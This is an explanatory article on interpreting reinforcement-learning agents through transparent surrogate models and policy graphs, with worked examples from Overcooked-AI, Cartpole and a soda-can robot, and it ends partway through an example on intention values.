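# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Agents by Fitting a Transparent Surrogate

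## What it means to explain an agent with a surrogate

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns through trial and reward to make a sequence of decisions. Its decision rule is often stored in a neural network, and nobody can read the rule from the network's numbers. To explain such an agent, called the original agent, one can record what it does after training and fit a second model, called the surrogate, that acts in much the same way and that people can read. One then uses the surrogate to answer questions about the original agent.

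### Agents, rewards and policies

Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, introduce the vocabulary with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is only the part of the robot that makes high-level decisions. The robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, along with the office and everyone in it. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the situation, which here is just whether the battery charge is high or low. It then picks an *action*: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. One step later the environment produces a new state and a *reward*, which is always a single number. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

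An *episode* is one run from a start to an end, such as one play of a game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, π(s) = a, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state, π(a|s). Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. Sutton and Barto also assume that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A task of this form is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

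The soda-can robot observes its battery charge exactly, but most agents have less complete information. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates three things that the soda-can example treats as one: the state of the world, the *observation* that reaches the agent, and the agent's internal state, which it updates after each observation and passes to its policy. A robot with one camera, for example, observes the room in front of it and may carry some memory of the room behind. Someone studying the agent from outside will usually have a record of its observations and actions but not of its memory, so identical observations in the record can be followed by different actions with no visible reason.

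A policy for two states and three actions can be written as a table with two lines. A network that takes in camera images or long lists of sensor readings has no such table. It computes each action from its parameters, and the effect of any one parameter depends on many of the others. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, point out that people struggle to understand as a whole even a model with a handful of interacting terms, while neural networks commonly have several thousand parameters. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, note that people who work beside robots may be free to inspect the control code and still learn nothing useful about what the robot will do.

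### From a record of behaviour to a readable model

To build a surrogate, one first runs the original agent, or watches someone else run it, and logs the situation, the action and the next situation at each step. The log might contain entries such as (high, search, high), (high, search, low) and (low, recharge, high).

The next step is to choose a transparent kind of model, such as a decision tree (a series of tests that ends in an action), a list of if–then rules, a short program or a graph. The features the model uses matter as much as its form, because a tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels is hardly more readable than the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes one solution for video games, a tree that tests the positions of the characters and objects on the screen.

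Fitting is ordinary statistics or machine learning. A tree-growing algorithm looks for the tests that best separate the recorded actions, while fitting a graph is mostly counting. One then checks the fitted model against the original agent, preferably on situations that weren't used in the fitting. If the match is poor, one changes the description of the situations or collects more data, then fits again. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) includes this loop in its workflow. It makes sense to use the model to answer questions, such as what the agent does when the charge is low, only once the match is good. One can also place the surrogate in the environment and use it to choose the actions, which makes it a *surrogate agent*.

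Fitting a surrogate doesn't require looking inside the network. A log of the agent's behaviour is enough, though access to the agent helps, because one can then test it on chosen situations. Researchers did this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, well before anyone did it for agents. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the idea to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant published a routine for extracting rules from a simple network. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a network's outputs. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates new inputs that would reach the branch it is splitting and labels them with the network's outputs. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases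 before each split. Because TREPAN treats the network as a black box, it would work for any opaque classifier.

Hayes and Shah brought the approach to robots in 2017. Their algorithms describe a robot's policy and answer general and targeted queries from human co-workers. They demonstrated the algorithms on controllers built from conditional logic, on tabular reinforcement learning and on deep reinforcement learning. One of their aims was to help non-experts diagnose faults.

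### Fidelity, task performance and simplicity

People judge a surrogate by three quantities. *Fidelity* is how closely its behaviour matches the original agent's. In the simplest version this is the share of situations in which the two choose the same action:

fidelity = 1 − Prob(surrogate's action ≠ original agent's action)

*Task performance* is how well an agent does the job, measured by return. The original agent and the surrogate agent each have their own task performance. *Simplicity* is how small the model is, measured by the number of rules, nodes or tests a reader has to take in.

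The soda-can robot shows how much these can differ. Sutton and Barto leave some of its numbers open, so this example uses invented values for those. Each step of searching collects 2 cans on average, unless the battery dies. Searching on a high charge leaves the charge high with probability 0.75 and otherwise reduces it to low. Searching on a low charge runs the battery flat half the time, and the robot then loses 3 points, collects no cans and has to be rescued and recharged. An episode lasts 100 steps and starts on a high charge.

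Suppose the original agent has learned badly and always searches, whatever its charge. It spends about two thirds of its steps on a high charge, earning 2 a step, and one third on a low charge, where the expected reward is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Its return is about 118. A surrogate with the single rule "always search" has a fidelity of 100% and the same return. It reproduces the agent's mistake, which somebody diagnosing the robot needs to see. Another surrogate searches on a high charge and recharges on a low one. Its fidelity is only about 67%, but its return is about 160. It is a better controller than the agent, but it misses the agent's mistake of searching on a low charge.

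If the careful policy is the original agent, low-charge steps make up about a fifth of its episode, so a surrogate that always searches matches it 80% of the time. This surrogate has one rule instead of two, but when it controls the robot, the return drops from 160 to 118. The percentage of matching actions counts the decision that keeps the battery from running out the same as any other.

The same thing happens with real data. For classifiers, accuracy (the share of correct answers) takes the place of return. On a data set of DNA promoters, Craven and Shavlik's network was right on 90.6% of the test cases and the tree extracted from it on 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. So the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network it was supposed to describe. Because there were only two classes, exactly one of the two was right whenever they disagreed, which means that only the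 tree was right on about 6% of the cases and only the network on about 9%. On heart disease, by contrast, the tree agreed with its network 94.1% of the time but was right only 81.8% of the time.

Zhou calls this the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. When the network gets a test case wrong, the extracted rules must either repeat the error, which lowers their accuracy, or give the right answer, which lowers their fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network. The dilemma also applies to agents, but a single action is seldom labeled correct or incorrect, and a mistake may only show in the return many steps later.

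Making a surrogate simpler can also make it less faithful. Craven and Shavlik allowed their trees at most 15 internal nodes, and noted that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network closely. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable might be a simplified account that misleads. Simplicity is also only a proxy for how well people understand a surrogate. Craven and Shavlik counted nodes and symbols because they had no good way to measure comprehension, and a ten-node graph is no use to a reader who doesn't know what its labels mean.

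### What a surrogate can cover

A *local* explanation concerns one choice of action, and a *global* explanation describes the whole policy. Many techniques for explaining neural agents come from work on classifiers and are local. They identify the features of the current state that influenced the decision. Topin and Veloso object in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that such explanations leave out what the agent will do next. A supervisor deciding whether to trust the system needs to know its expected future actions, and cannot judge the agent's overall competence from explanations of single states.

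Surrogates can be local or global. Mern and colleagues build a local one. They simulate the original agent many times from one starting state and group the runs into a tree whose branches are the courses of action that may follow, each with its probability. The tree covers only futures reachable from that start, and this narrow scope lets a small model stay close to the original. A global surrogate has to cover everything the agent does, but one can usually get local answers from it too, by looking up the entry for the situation in question.

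A surrogate explains an agent after training ("post hoc"). The alternative is to train an agent whose policy is transparent from the start ("intrinsic"). Fidelity is not an issue for such an agent, because the policy one reads is the policy that acts. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024, lists 54 works with policies readable by design and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque policy. The gap is narrower than it looks, since about a dozen of the 54 did not aim at interpretability, and the number of papers on each approach is weak evidence of which is better. There are two practical reasons to use a surrogate. First, constraining a network's architecture and training can make the agent worse at its task, as Mern and colleagues note. Second, a transparent design doesn't help someone who has to examine an agent that another party built. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues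 assume an examiner without access to the network, the design criteria or even the reward function.

Among the 34 surrogates in Saulières's count, 17 are decision trees and 9 are graphs, and this reflects a difference in what they model. A tree normally models the policy alone, π(a|s). From it one can learn that the robot recharges when its charge is low. It holds no information about what follows. For that one needs a *world model*, an estimate P(s′|s,a) of which situation follows when the agent takes a given action in a given situation. A *policy graph* joins the two. Its nodes are situations described in readable terms, and its edges carry actions and estimated probabilities, obtained by multiplying the parts:

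P(s′, a | s) = π(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

With such a graph, one can follow the careful robot forward. It searches, and one time in four the charge drops, so the robot recharges and then searches again. However, the world model is limited by how its data are collected. A log of the careful robot contains no instance of searching on a low charge, so the graph cannot show why that would be a bad idea.

The literature does not agree on where to draw the line between modelling the policy and modelling the world. Saulières classifies Hayes and Shah's work as a method that makes the MDP readable, but classifies a later policy graph as a surrogate for the policy, even though Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe that graph as an extension of Hayes and Shah's work.

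### An account of the agent, or its replacement

People want surrogates for two purposes: to understand an opaque system, or to use it as a tool for producing a system that is both good and readable. In his paper on rule extraction, Zhou mainly criticizes researchers for confusing the two, and he concludes that they need different criteria. He would keep fidelity and drop accuracy when the goal is to explain the network, and do the reverse when the goal is to replace it. When rules are meant as an explanation, he even counts it against them if they are more accurate than the network, since such rules cannot tell anyone how the network works.

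Applied to agents, the first half of this seems right. A surrogate that recharges when its battery is low is a bad explanation of a robot that doesn't, no matter how many cans the surrogate collects. The second half is probably too strong. An operator may trust the original agent because it has passed months of testing, and a replacement that earns the same return in a different way has not passed those tests. Fidelity to the original then still gives the operator some reason to think that the test results apply to the replacement.

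In practice, one surrogate can serve both purposes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe transparent surrogate agents, from earlier work on policy graphs, that follow a policy derived from the graph and behave comparably to the original. Running a surrogate in this way also tests it as an explanation, since a surrogate that fails at a task the original agent manages must have left out something the task depends on. Mern and colleagues replace the original agent only in part. The original network still chooses the actions, but only from those the tree allows at each step. A person who has inspected the tree beforehand therefore knows every sequence of actions the agent can take until it reaches the end of a branch and needs a new tree.

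## Building a policy graph from recorded behaviour

A policy graph is a set of frequencies computed from a log of an agent's behaviour. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the terms that describe the agent's situation takes most of the work and is where most mistakes can occur.

Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game, is a good example. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it up with a dish and deliver it to a service counter. At each step a cook moves up, down, left or right, interacts with whatever it is facing, or stays put. One cook is the original agent, and the other is its partner.

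### From the log to discretised states

The first step is to log the trained agent's behaviour over many runs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built each Overcooked graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. A raw state in this game lists where each cook stands, which way it faces, what it holds, and the objects lying about the kitchen.

They advise saving all of it, although the graph will use only part, because the people who want explanations may change, and so may their questions. A designer with the raw log can try a new description on the old data, but one who saved only the descriptions has to run the agent again, which may be impossible if it belongs to someone else.

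The log should also reflect the agent's current policy. Training usually produces a large store of transitions, but earlier versions of the agent chose many of the actions in it. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso reuse such stores but discard every transition in which the current policy would have acted differently.

The next step is to simplify the raw states. A *predicate* is a readable feature of a situation with a few possible values, such as "held: onion". The *discretiser* maps each raw state to its combination of predicate values. Raw states that agree on every predicate become the same discretised state, and so the same node in the graph. Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, also need to be discretised, but the six actions of an Overcooked cook are already discrete.

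### Counting

Once the log consists of discretised states, one counts. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent acted in state s, N(s,a) the number of times it chose action a there, and N(s,a,s′) the number of times that choice led to state s′. The two estimates are

P(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s)

P(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

Suppose the log contains 50 occurrences of a state in which the agent is holding a dish and facing the onion dispenser, and its partner is to the south. The agent moved right 40 times. In 36 of those cases the partner was then to the southwest, as expected if the partner had stood still. In the other 4 the partner had also moved right and was still to the south. The remaining 10 times the agent interacted with the dispenser, which has no effect when the agent's hands are full, so the state stayed the same.

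| Action | Next state | Count | P(a\|s) | P(s′\|s,a) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | one step right, partner southwest | 36 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| right | one step right, partner south | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| interact | unchanged | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

Every line of the table becomes an edge of the graph. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that each non-zero probability gets an edge. The paper's Python library, pgeon, builds the graph from a running environment or from a file of saved traces. Two nodes can have several edges between them, one for each action that leads from the first to the second, and one action can lead to several nodes. The probabilities on the edges leaving a node add up to 1, unless the log records no action there, as when an episode ends in that state.

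The last column applies the product rule for a policy graph's edges, P(s′,a|s) = P(a|s) · P(s′|s,a). For the first line this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is also 36/50. The rule holds for any probabilities, so splitting the product assumes nothing about the agent. Keeping the factors separate is useful because the first describes how often the agent chooses each action in a given state, while the second, the world model, describes how the kitchen responds. One can look up where "interact" leads regardless of how seldom the agent chooses it. If further training made the agent choose "right" only half the time, the 0.8 would be out of date, but the 0.9 could still be used.

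That separation is imperfect for two reasons. First, the "world" is everything outside the agent, which here includes the partner. The 0.9 reflects how often this partner moves right, so it might be wrong for another partner, even in the same kitchen. Second, a discretised state covers many raw states, and the 0.9 is an average over them, weighted by how often the agent was in each. An agent that behaves differently would visit them in different proportions and could produce a different average. This second problem shrinks as the predicates capture more of the raw state.

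Because of the split, the two estimates can also come from different logs. The old training transitions that Topin and Veloso throw out could fill some of the gaps that a careful agent's log leaves in the world model. They are still evidence of what the actions lead to, though not of what the agent does now.

### Choosing the predicates

For Overcooked, Tormos and colleagues use ten predicates, two of which concern the partner.

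| Predicate | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| held | what the agent holds | onion, tomato, dish, soup, nothing (5) |
| held_partner | what the partner holds | the same 5 |
| pot_state | the pot | empty, waiting, cooking, finished (4) |
| onion_pos, tomato_pos, dish_pos, pot_pos, service_pos, soup_pos | the next action on the quickest way to that object | up, down, left, right, interact, stay (6 each) |
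| partner_zone | where the partner is | 8 compass directions |

The six position predicates cleverly record directions instead of the agent's coordinates. For example, "pot_pos: left" means that the quickest route to the pot starts with a step to the left. Readers can understand this without a map of the kitchen, which they would need for "column 5, row 1", and it means the same in every kitchen. The predicates also merge all the squares from which the quickest routes start in the same directions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compute these values with a route planner that comes with the game. If the agent holds an onion, "pot_pos" is "left" and the agent moves left, the graph shows an agent heading for the pot. But it can't show how the agent's network finds its way around a counter, because the planner has already worked out the route.

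Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues list four properties of a good description. It should have a measure of how far apart two states are, usually the number of predicates whose values differ. It should have few enough states that new observations mostly fall into states already in the log. The reader should understand the predicates, and the predicates should be able to express any aim the reader wants to test for. Testing whether the agent aims to deliver soup, for example, requires predicates for holding soup and facing the service counter. The researchers think anyone can propose a discretiser, though an expert will need fewer attempts to find a good one.

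Even in simple tasks the first attempt can fail. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability*, worked with Cartpole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The raw state is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. They started from ten yes-or-no predicates:

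- The pole is falling left or falling right (it leans to one side and is moving further that way).
- The pole is stabilising on the left or on the right (it leans to one side and is moving back).
- The pole is standing up (its angle is between −0.0005 and 0.0005).
- The cart is moving left or moving right.
- The cart is far left (position −2 or less), far right (2 or more) or near the middle.

The researchers recorded 2,000 runs of up to 200 steps for each trained agent. When they ran the resulting graph as an agent, it dropped the pole or left the track in a large share of the runs. They suspected that the trained agent had learned something the predicates could not express, namely that a leaning pole can be stable because the cart is moving along underneath it. They added two predicates, "stuck left" and "stuck right", and the graph then worked. As printed, the definitions make a leaning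 pole "stuck" only if it is neither falling nor stabilising, which requires an angular velocity of exactly zero, so the program probably treats very small velocities as zero. The ten original predicates were all sensible and readable, but it would have been hard to notice from the list that a case was missing.

### Why richer descriptions need more data

The Cartpole predicates allow only a few dozen combinations, against up to 400,000 recorded steps per agent. The Overcooked predicates allow far more:

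5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800

The factors are the two "held" predicates, the pot, the six position predicates and the partner's direction. The log has 600,000 steps (1,500 episodes of 400 steps), so it would contain less than 2% of the combinations even if the agent never visited the same state twice.

This comparison overstates the problem, because most combinations never occur. In a kitchen without tomatoes, nobody holds one and "tomato_pos" never changes, which reduces the number of combinations to about 4 million. The dispensers and the service counter don't move, so the agent's position largely fixes several of the position predicates. But a kitchen with two pots has more combinations. Tormos and colleagues' interface describes each pot separately, so the second pot's state and direction multiply the full total by 24, to almost 900 million.

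The precision of the estimates depends on how many recordings each state gets. With 50 recordings, the standard error of the 0.8 in the example is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.06. If the state's description ignored what the partner holds, adding that predicate would split the 50 recordings among its five values. With an even split, each new state would have 10 recordings, and the standard error would rise to 0.13. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because successive steps of an episode resemble one another and so aren't independent samples. The world model's estimates are less precise still, because it divides the recordings again by action. In the example, "interact" left the state unchanged 10 times out of 10. If the true probability were only 75%, that result would still occur about once in 18 tries.

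So each added predicate makes the states more specific and the estimates less certain. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe this as a conflict between interpretability and reliability. With few predicates, the graph has too few terms that the reader understands, but with many, there is too little data for each state. They add that the situations people most want explained are often rare, so the states for those situations are the first to have too few recordings.

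They measured part of the trade-off with *entropy*, the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has 1. The entropy of the agent's choice in a state is

H_a(s) = −Σ P(a|s) · log₂ P(a|s)

where the sum runs over the actions. The world entropy H_w(s) is the same calculation for the next state, done for each action and then averaged over the actions according to how often the agent takes them. In the example, H_a is 0.72 bits and H_w is 0.38 bits.

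Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compared four discretisers for each agent. The smallest left out both predicates about the partner, and the largest included them. For one trained agent, in a cramped kitchen with a single pot, going from the smallest to the largest lowered the action entropy from 1.68 to 1.43 bits and raised the world entropy from 0.44 to 1.02 bits. Including the partner predicates made the agent's actions easier to predict, but made the next state harder to predict because it now included the partner's position and what the partner was holding.

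However, some of the fall in action entropy could come from having too few observations per state. Splitting states more finely can never raise the average action entropy on the same log, and a state that occurs only once has an action entropy of zero however erratic the agent is. The experiment also included an agent that acted at random in the same kitchen. No predicate can help to predict its choices, so its fall in entropy, from 2.57 to 2.54 bits, must come from having too few observations. The trained agent's entropy fell by much more, 0.25 bits, so most of that fall seems to come from the finer states predicting its actions better.

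### When the current state isn't enough

Predicting several steps ahead means multiplying probabilities along a path through the graph. This assumes that the next step depends only on the current discretised state, just as an MDP assumes it depends only on the current state. The raw game may well satisfy the MDP assumption, but the discretised version often doesn't, because the discretiser discards information that matters later.

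For example, a pot starts cooking when the third onion goes in, but "pot_state" has only four values, so pots with one onion and pots with two share the value "waiting". In the log, half of the onions that go into a waiting pot are second onions, which leave it waiting, and half are third onions, which start the cooking. The graph therefore gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. This summarises the log correctly but is wrong for a pot that has just received its first onion, which always needs exactly two more. If one follows the graph forward and ignores the other predicates, such a pot needs one more onion with probability 0.5, two with probability 0.25, and three or more with probability 0.25. The average is still two, but three quarters of the simulated pots start cooking after the wrong number of onions.

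The fix is to add the missing piece of history to the state. One could split "waiting" into "one onion" and "two onions", or add a predicate that counts the onions since the pot was last empty. Either way, the pot has five possible conditions instead of four, and the total number of combinations rises by a quarter, to 46,656,000. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues mention the harder case of an agent whose decisions depend on earlier states as well as the current one. A predicate for the agent's previous action would help with some such agents, but it would multiply the number of combinations by six. Adding the whole previous state would square the number, to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, which is more than any log could cover. In practice, one has to guess which fact about the past matters and add only that one.

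Topin and Veloso stated the assumption openly and tested how much harm it does. They used an invented manufacturing task in which the agent makes items out of other items until it has the one it wants. They used their graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead and compared these predictions with the true probabilities. When actions were deterministic, the predictions stayed correct. When making an item used up its ingredients only some of the time, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps but never collapsed. They concluded that the assumption was reasonable. However, this was an easy test. They built the graphs from half of the task's non-terminal states, and the features listed every item the agent had, so nothing like the hidden onion count could arise.

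### Leaving the choice of states to an algorithm

Writing predicates by hand takes knowledge of the task and several attempts. An algorithm can instead divide the raw states, and the three best-known methods use different criteria for a good division.

*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) grows a decision tree whose leaves serve as the states. It scores each possible split by how similar three things are within each part: the agent's actions, the value (the reward the agent goes on to collect, with later rewards counting for less), and the change in the state from one step to the next. An ordinary tree uses only the actions. TripleTree divides each score by the corresponding variation in the whole data set, to put the scores on the same scale, and adds them up with weights the user chooses. It splits the leaf with the most remaining variation first, counting larger leaves more heavily, and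 stops at a set number of leaves.

The test used a car on a straight road, with position and speed as the two features and 10,000 recorded steps for each of four reward schemes. A tree that weighted actions, value and changes in state equally eventually predicted actions and changes in state almost as well as a tree that optimised only one of these, but it needed more leaves. Its predictions of value lost more accuracy. The suggested weights for this task were 0.6 for value and 0.2 each for actions and changes in state.

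A TripleTree leaf is a box, such as "position between 1.2 and 1.8 and speed below 0.03". The box is easy to understand if its features are, and Bewley and Lawry assume that each feature has a plain meaning. Boxes defined on pixels would mean nothing. Even with good features, the limits can look arbitrary, and the boxes have no names. The tree also records how often the agent moves from each leaf to each other leaf and how long it stays before moving. It doesn't separate these figures by action, so they only describe transitions under this agent's policy. They can't serve as P(s′|s,a) or show where a different action would lead.

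Topin and Veloso's *abstract policy graphs* begin by sorting the recorded states by the agent's action, which gives one group for each action. The algorithm then splits the groups on yes-or-no features, always choosing the feature that makes the most difference to the value. The importance of a feature f in a group is

I_f = (q₁ − q₀) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₁ and q₀ are the average values of the states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the group that those states make up. The sign of the importance shows the direction of the effect, but the algorithm ranks features by absolute value. It stops when no feature in any group has an importance above a threshold. In the manufacturing task the threshold was 1, the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions.

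Suppose having a certain part raises the average value from −6 to −2. If half of the states in a group have the part, its importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the algorithm splits the group. If only 1% of them have it, its importance is about 0.4, and the group stays whole. A rare feature can therefore disappear from the graph even when it greatly affects the value of the states that have it.

The graph's nodes are quite readable. In one graph, a node covers all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the action there is to make item 1. Those two items are the ingredients of item 1, so a supervisor can compare the node with the recipe. The graphs also stayed small. Across Topin and Veloso's tasks, which had between 32 and about a billion states, the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. But the method only works for deterministic policies, and it needs yes-or-no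 features. Somebody has to turn continuous measurements into such features first, which is much the same work as writing predicates. The method also divides states by action first, so one can place a new state in the graph only if one already knows what the agent does in it.

The third method combines an automatic division with human words. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, call it CAPS, for Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries. It starts from no more than 500 recorded steps. A clustering algorithm called CLTree mixes the recorded states with artificial ones spread evenly over the whole range and grows a decision tree that tells the real ones from the artificial ones. The leaves with many real states mark the regions where the agent spends its time. Cutting the tree off at different heights gives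 a coarser or a finer set of regions. CAPS picks the height with the lowest total of

value error + average action entropy + λ · number of regions

The last term penalises large graphs, and λ sets how strongly. The value error compares the average value of the states in a region with the value predicted from the graph's transitions. The formula as printed leaves the current step's reward out of that prediction, so even a perfect set of regions would show some error in a task that gives a reward at every step.

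After forming the regions, CAPS labels them using simple predicates supplied by the user, such as "moving left slowly". It gives a region each predicate that holds in more than a set share of the region's states, and joins predicates with "or" if they exclude each other. The labels don't affect the regions, so a badly chosen predicate can't make the graph less faithful, as it can in a hand-written policy graph, where the predicates are the states. However, a region may not match anything the user has a word for. In Cartpole, CAPS gave one region a label in which the pole is standing up, the cart is moving left or right, and the cart is on the left or in the middle. This label specifies the pole's position but rules out very little about the cart.

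Liu and colleagues tested how readable the graphs are on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. They showed 163 online workers a still picture of the car, gave most of them one of three kinds of graph, and asked which node matched the picture and what the agent would do next. With a CAPS graph, 70% got both right, compared with 16% for a graph from an earlier clustering method and 3% for one of Topin and Veloso's graphs. Only the CAPS graphs had verbal labels, so the experiment can't show whether the CAPS regions are any better than the others. It is good evidence that people need words on the nodes, which hand-written predicates supply from the start.

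Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues similarly object that automatic predicates may not be meaningful to people. A decision tree might separate "sugar high" from "sugar low" at a threshold that is useful for the tree but means nothing to a doctor. For Overcooked, they wrote the predicates by hand and found that this worked well enough.

The methods also differ in the information they need about the agent. Hand-written predicates and counting require only states and actions. CAPS also needs the agent's value function and, for a stochastic policy, the probability of each action. Topin and Veloso's method uses the value function too, and TripleTree computes values from the recorded rewards. An outside examiner often has no value function, action probabilities or rewards. The examiner can then either run TripleTree with the weight on value set to zero or write the predicates by hand.

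## Answering questions about the agent from the graph

Hayes and Shah wanted their robots to answer three kinds of question: what the robot will do in certain states, when it takes a certain action, and why it did not take a certain action in a certain state. A policy graph already contains the numbers needed to answer them, and the algorithms that do so are short and each deal with a single action. Answering questions about what the agent is trying to achieve requires a person's guess about what the agent wants, which the log doesn't contain.

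### What, when and why not

To find out what the agent will do in a set of states X, such as all states with a finished soup in the pot, the algorithm looks up the recorded states in X and combines their action probabilities. If each state counts in proportion to how often the agent was in it, the result is

P(a|X) = Σ P(s) · P(a|s) / Σ P(s)

where the sums run over the recorded states in X, and P(s) is the share of all recorded steps that the agent spent in s. The weights matter. Suppose X has two states, one with 90 recordings in which the agent interacts 90% of the time, and one with 10 recordings in which it interacts 10% of the time. The weighted answer is 82%, but a plain average would give 50%.

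X can also be a single state. For an Overcooked cook that holds soup and faces the service counter, the most probable action is "interact", which delivers the soup. If the log has no state in X, the algorithm uses the recorded state that differs from X in the fewest predicates. If no recorded state is close enough, it returns the same probability for all six actions. These equal probabilities only mean that there are no data, though a reader could easily take them for a prediction that the agent will behave erratically.

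To find out when the agent takes action a, the algorithm goes through every node of the graph and makes two lists: the states in which a is the most probable action, and all the others. The list for "interact" includes a state in which the agent's hands are empty, the pot is cooking, the agent faces the dishes, the onions and the pot are to the left, the service counter is to the right, and the nearest soup is up. Someone who knows the game will see that the agent is fetching a dish for the soup, and that only the first three facts matter. The algorithm doesn't separate these from the rest, and a large graph can produce a very long list. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite a much more useful answer from Hayes and Shah's robot, which said that it moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. Getting such an answer from the list requires finding the smallest set of predicates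 that is enough to predict the action.

The list also leaves out states where the agent takes the action fairly often but not most often. In the earlier example, the cook interacts 20% of the time when it holds a dish and faces the onion dispenser, but that state would not appear on the list for "interact".

"Why did the agent not take action a here?" is the hardest of the three questions to answer. The algorithm collects the recorded states within a chosen distance of the current one, keeps those in which a is the most probable action, and returns the predicates that differ. If it finds no such states, it gives no explanation and suggests a larger distance.

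For example, suppose a cook holds a dish and faces the dish pile while the pot is cooking, and someone asks why it didn't move up. This state isn't in the log, so the algorithm uses a recorded state that differs only in the direction of the dishes. The usual action there is "left". Among the nearby states in which the cook does move up, one differs from this substitute in three ways:

| Predicate | Cook moves left | Cook moves up |
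|---|---|---|
| pot_pos | up | right |
| service_pos | down | right |
| soup_pos | left | up |

A person reading the table may notice that the cook moves towards the nearest soup in both cases. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the reader. The algorithm returned three differences without indicating which one matters or whether any of them caused the choice. Testing the explanation would require finding or creating states in which only the direction of the soup changes.

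### Desires

If someone asks a cook why they put a pot of water on the hob, the answer "The hob was free" may be true, but most people would rather hear that the cook wants to make pasta. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use this example to show that the basic questions don't cover an agent's intentions. They cite research by psychologist Bertram Malle, in which about three quarters of people's explanations of intentional behaviour gave the person's reasons, meaning what they intended and how the action would help.

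To get such explanations from a policy graph, one first writes down a *desire*, a hypothesis that the agent wants to take a certain action a_d in a certain set of states S_d. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three for Overcooked, all with "interact" as the action:

- To deliver soup: the agent holds soup and faces the service counter.
- To start cooking: the agent holds an onion and faces an empty pot.
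- To cook: the agent holds an onion and faces a pot that already has an onion in it but isn't full.

The researchers came up with these desires by thinking about the game, not by looking inside the agent. This leaves open whether the agent itself has anything like a desire.

Two numbers give a quick test of each hypothesis. P(S_d) is how often the agent is in a position to fulfil the desire, and P(a_d|S_d) is how often it takes the desired action when it is. In one kitchen, for example, a trained agent often put onions in the pot but never delivered soup when it had the chance, so the hypothesis that it wants to deliver soup is wrong.

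The most striking case was an agent trained to cooperate with an imitation of a human player. In a kitchen divided into two separate halves, the agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the three desires. Its partner did all the work, but training appeared to have succeeded because the pair scored about 102 points per episode, compared with about 4 for a pair that included an agent acting at random.

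The failed agent's actions seem to have followed some pattern unrelated to making soup, although Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call its behaviour random. They measured its action entropy in this kitchen at between 1.74 and 1.86 bits, depending on the predicates, compared with about 2.58 bits for an agent that did act at random.

### Intention values

An agent is seldom in exactly the right place to fulfil a desire. P(S_d) was low for every agent, so desires alone can explain very few of its steps. The *intention value* I_d(s) extends the explanation backwards. It is the probability that the agent, starting from s, will go on to fulfil the desire d:

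I_d(s) = Σ P(path) · P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths from s to a state in S_d, except those on which the agent has already fulfilled the desire. A path's probability is the product of its edge probabilities P(s′,a|s).

Take a cook who wants to deliver soup. In state s₂ it holds the soup and faces the service counter, and it interacts with probability 0.9. State s₁ is one step away and leads to s₂ with probability 0.8. All other branches end in failure. Then

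I_d(s₂) = 0.9

I_d(s₁) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

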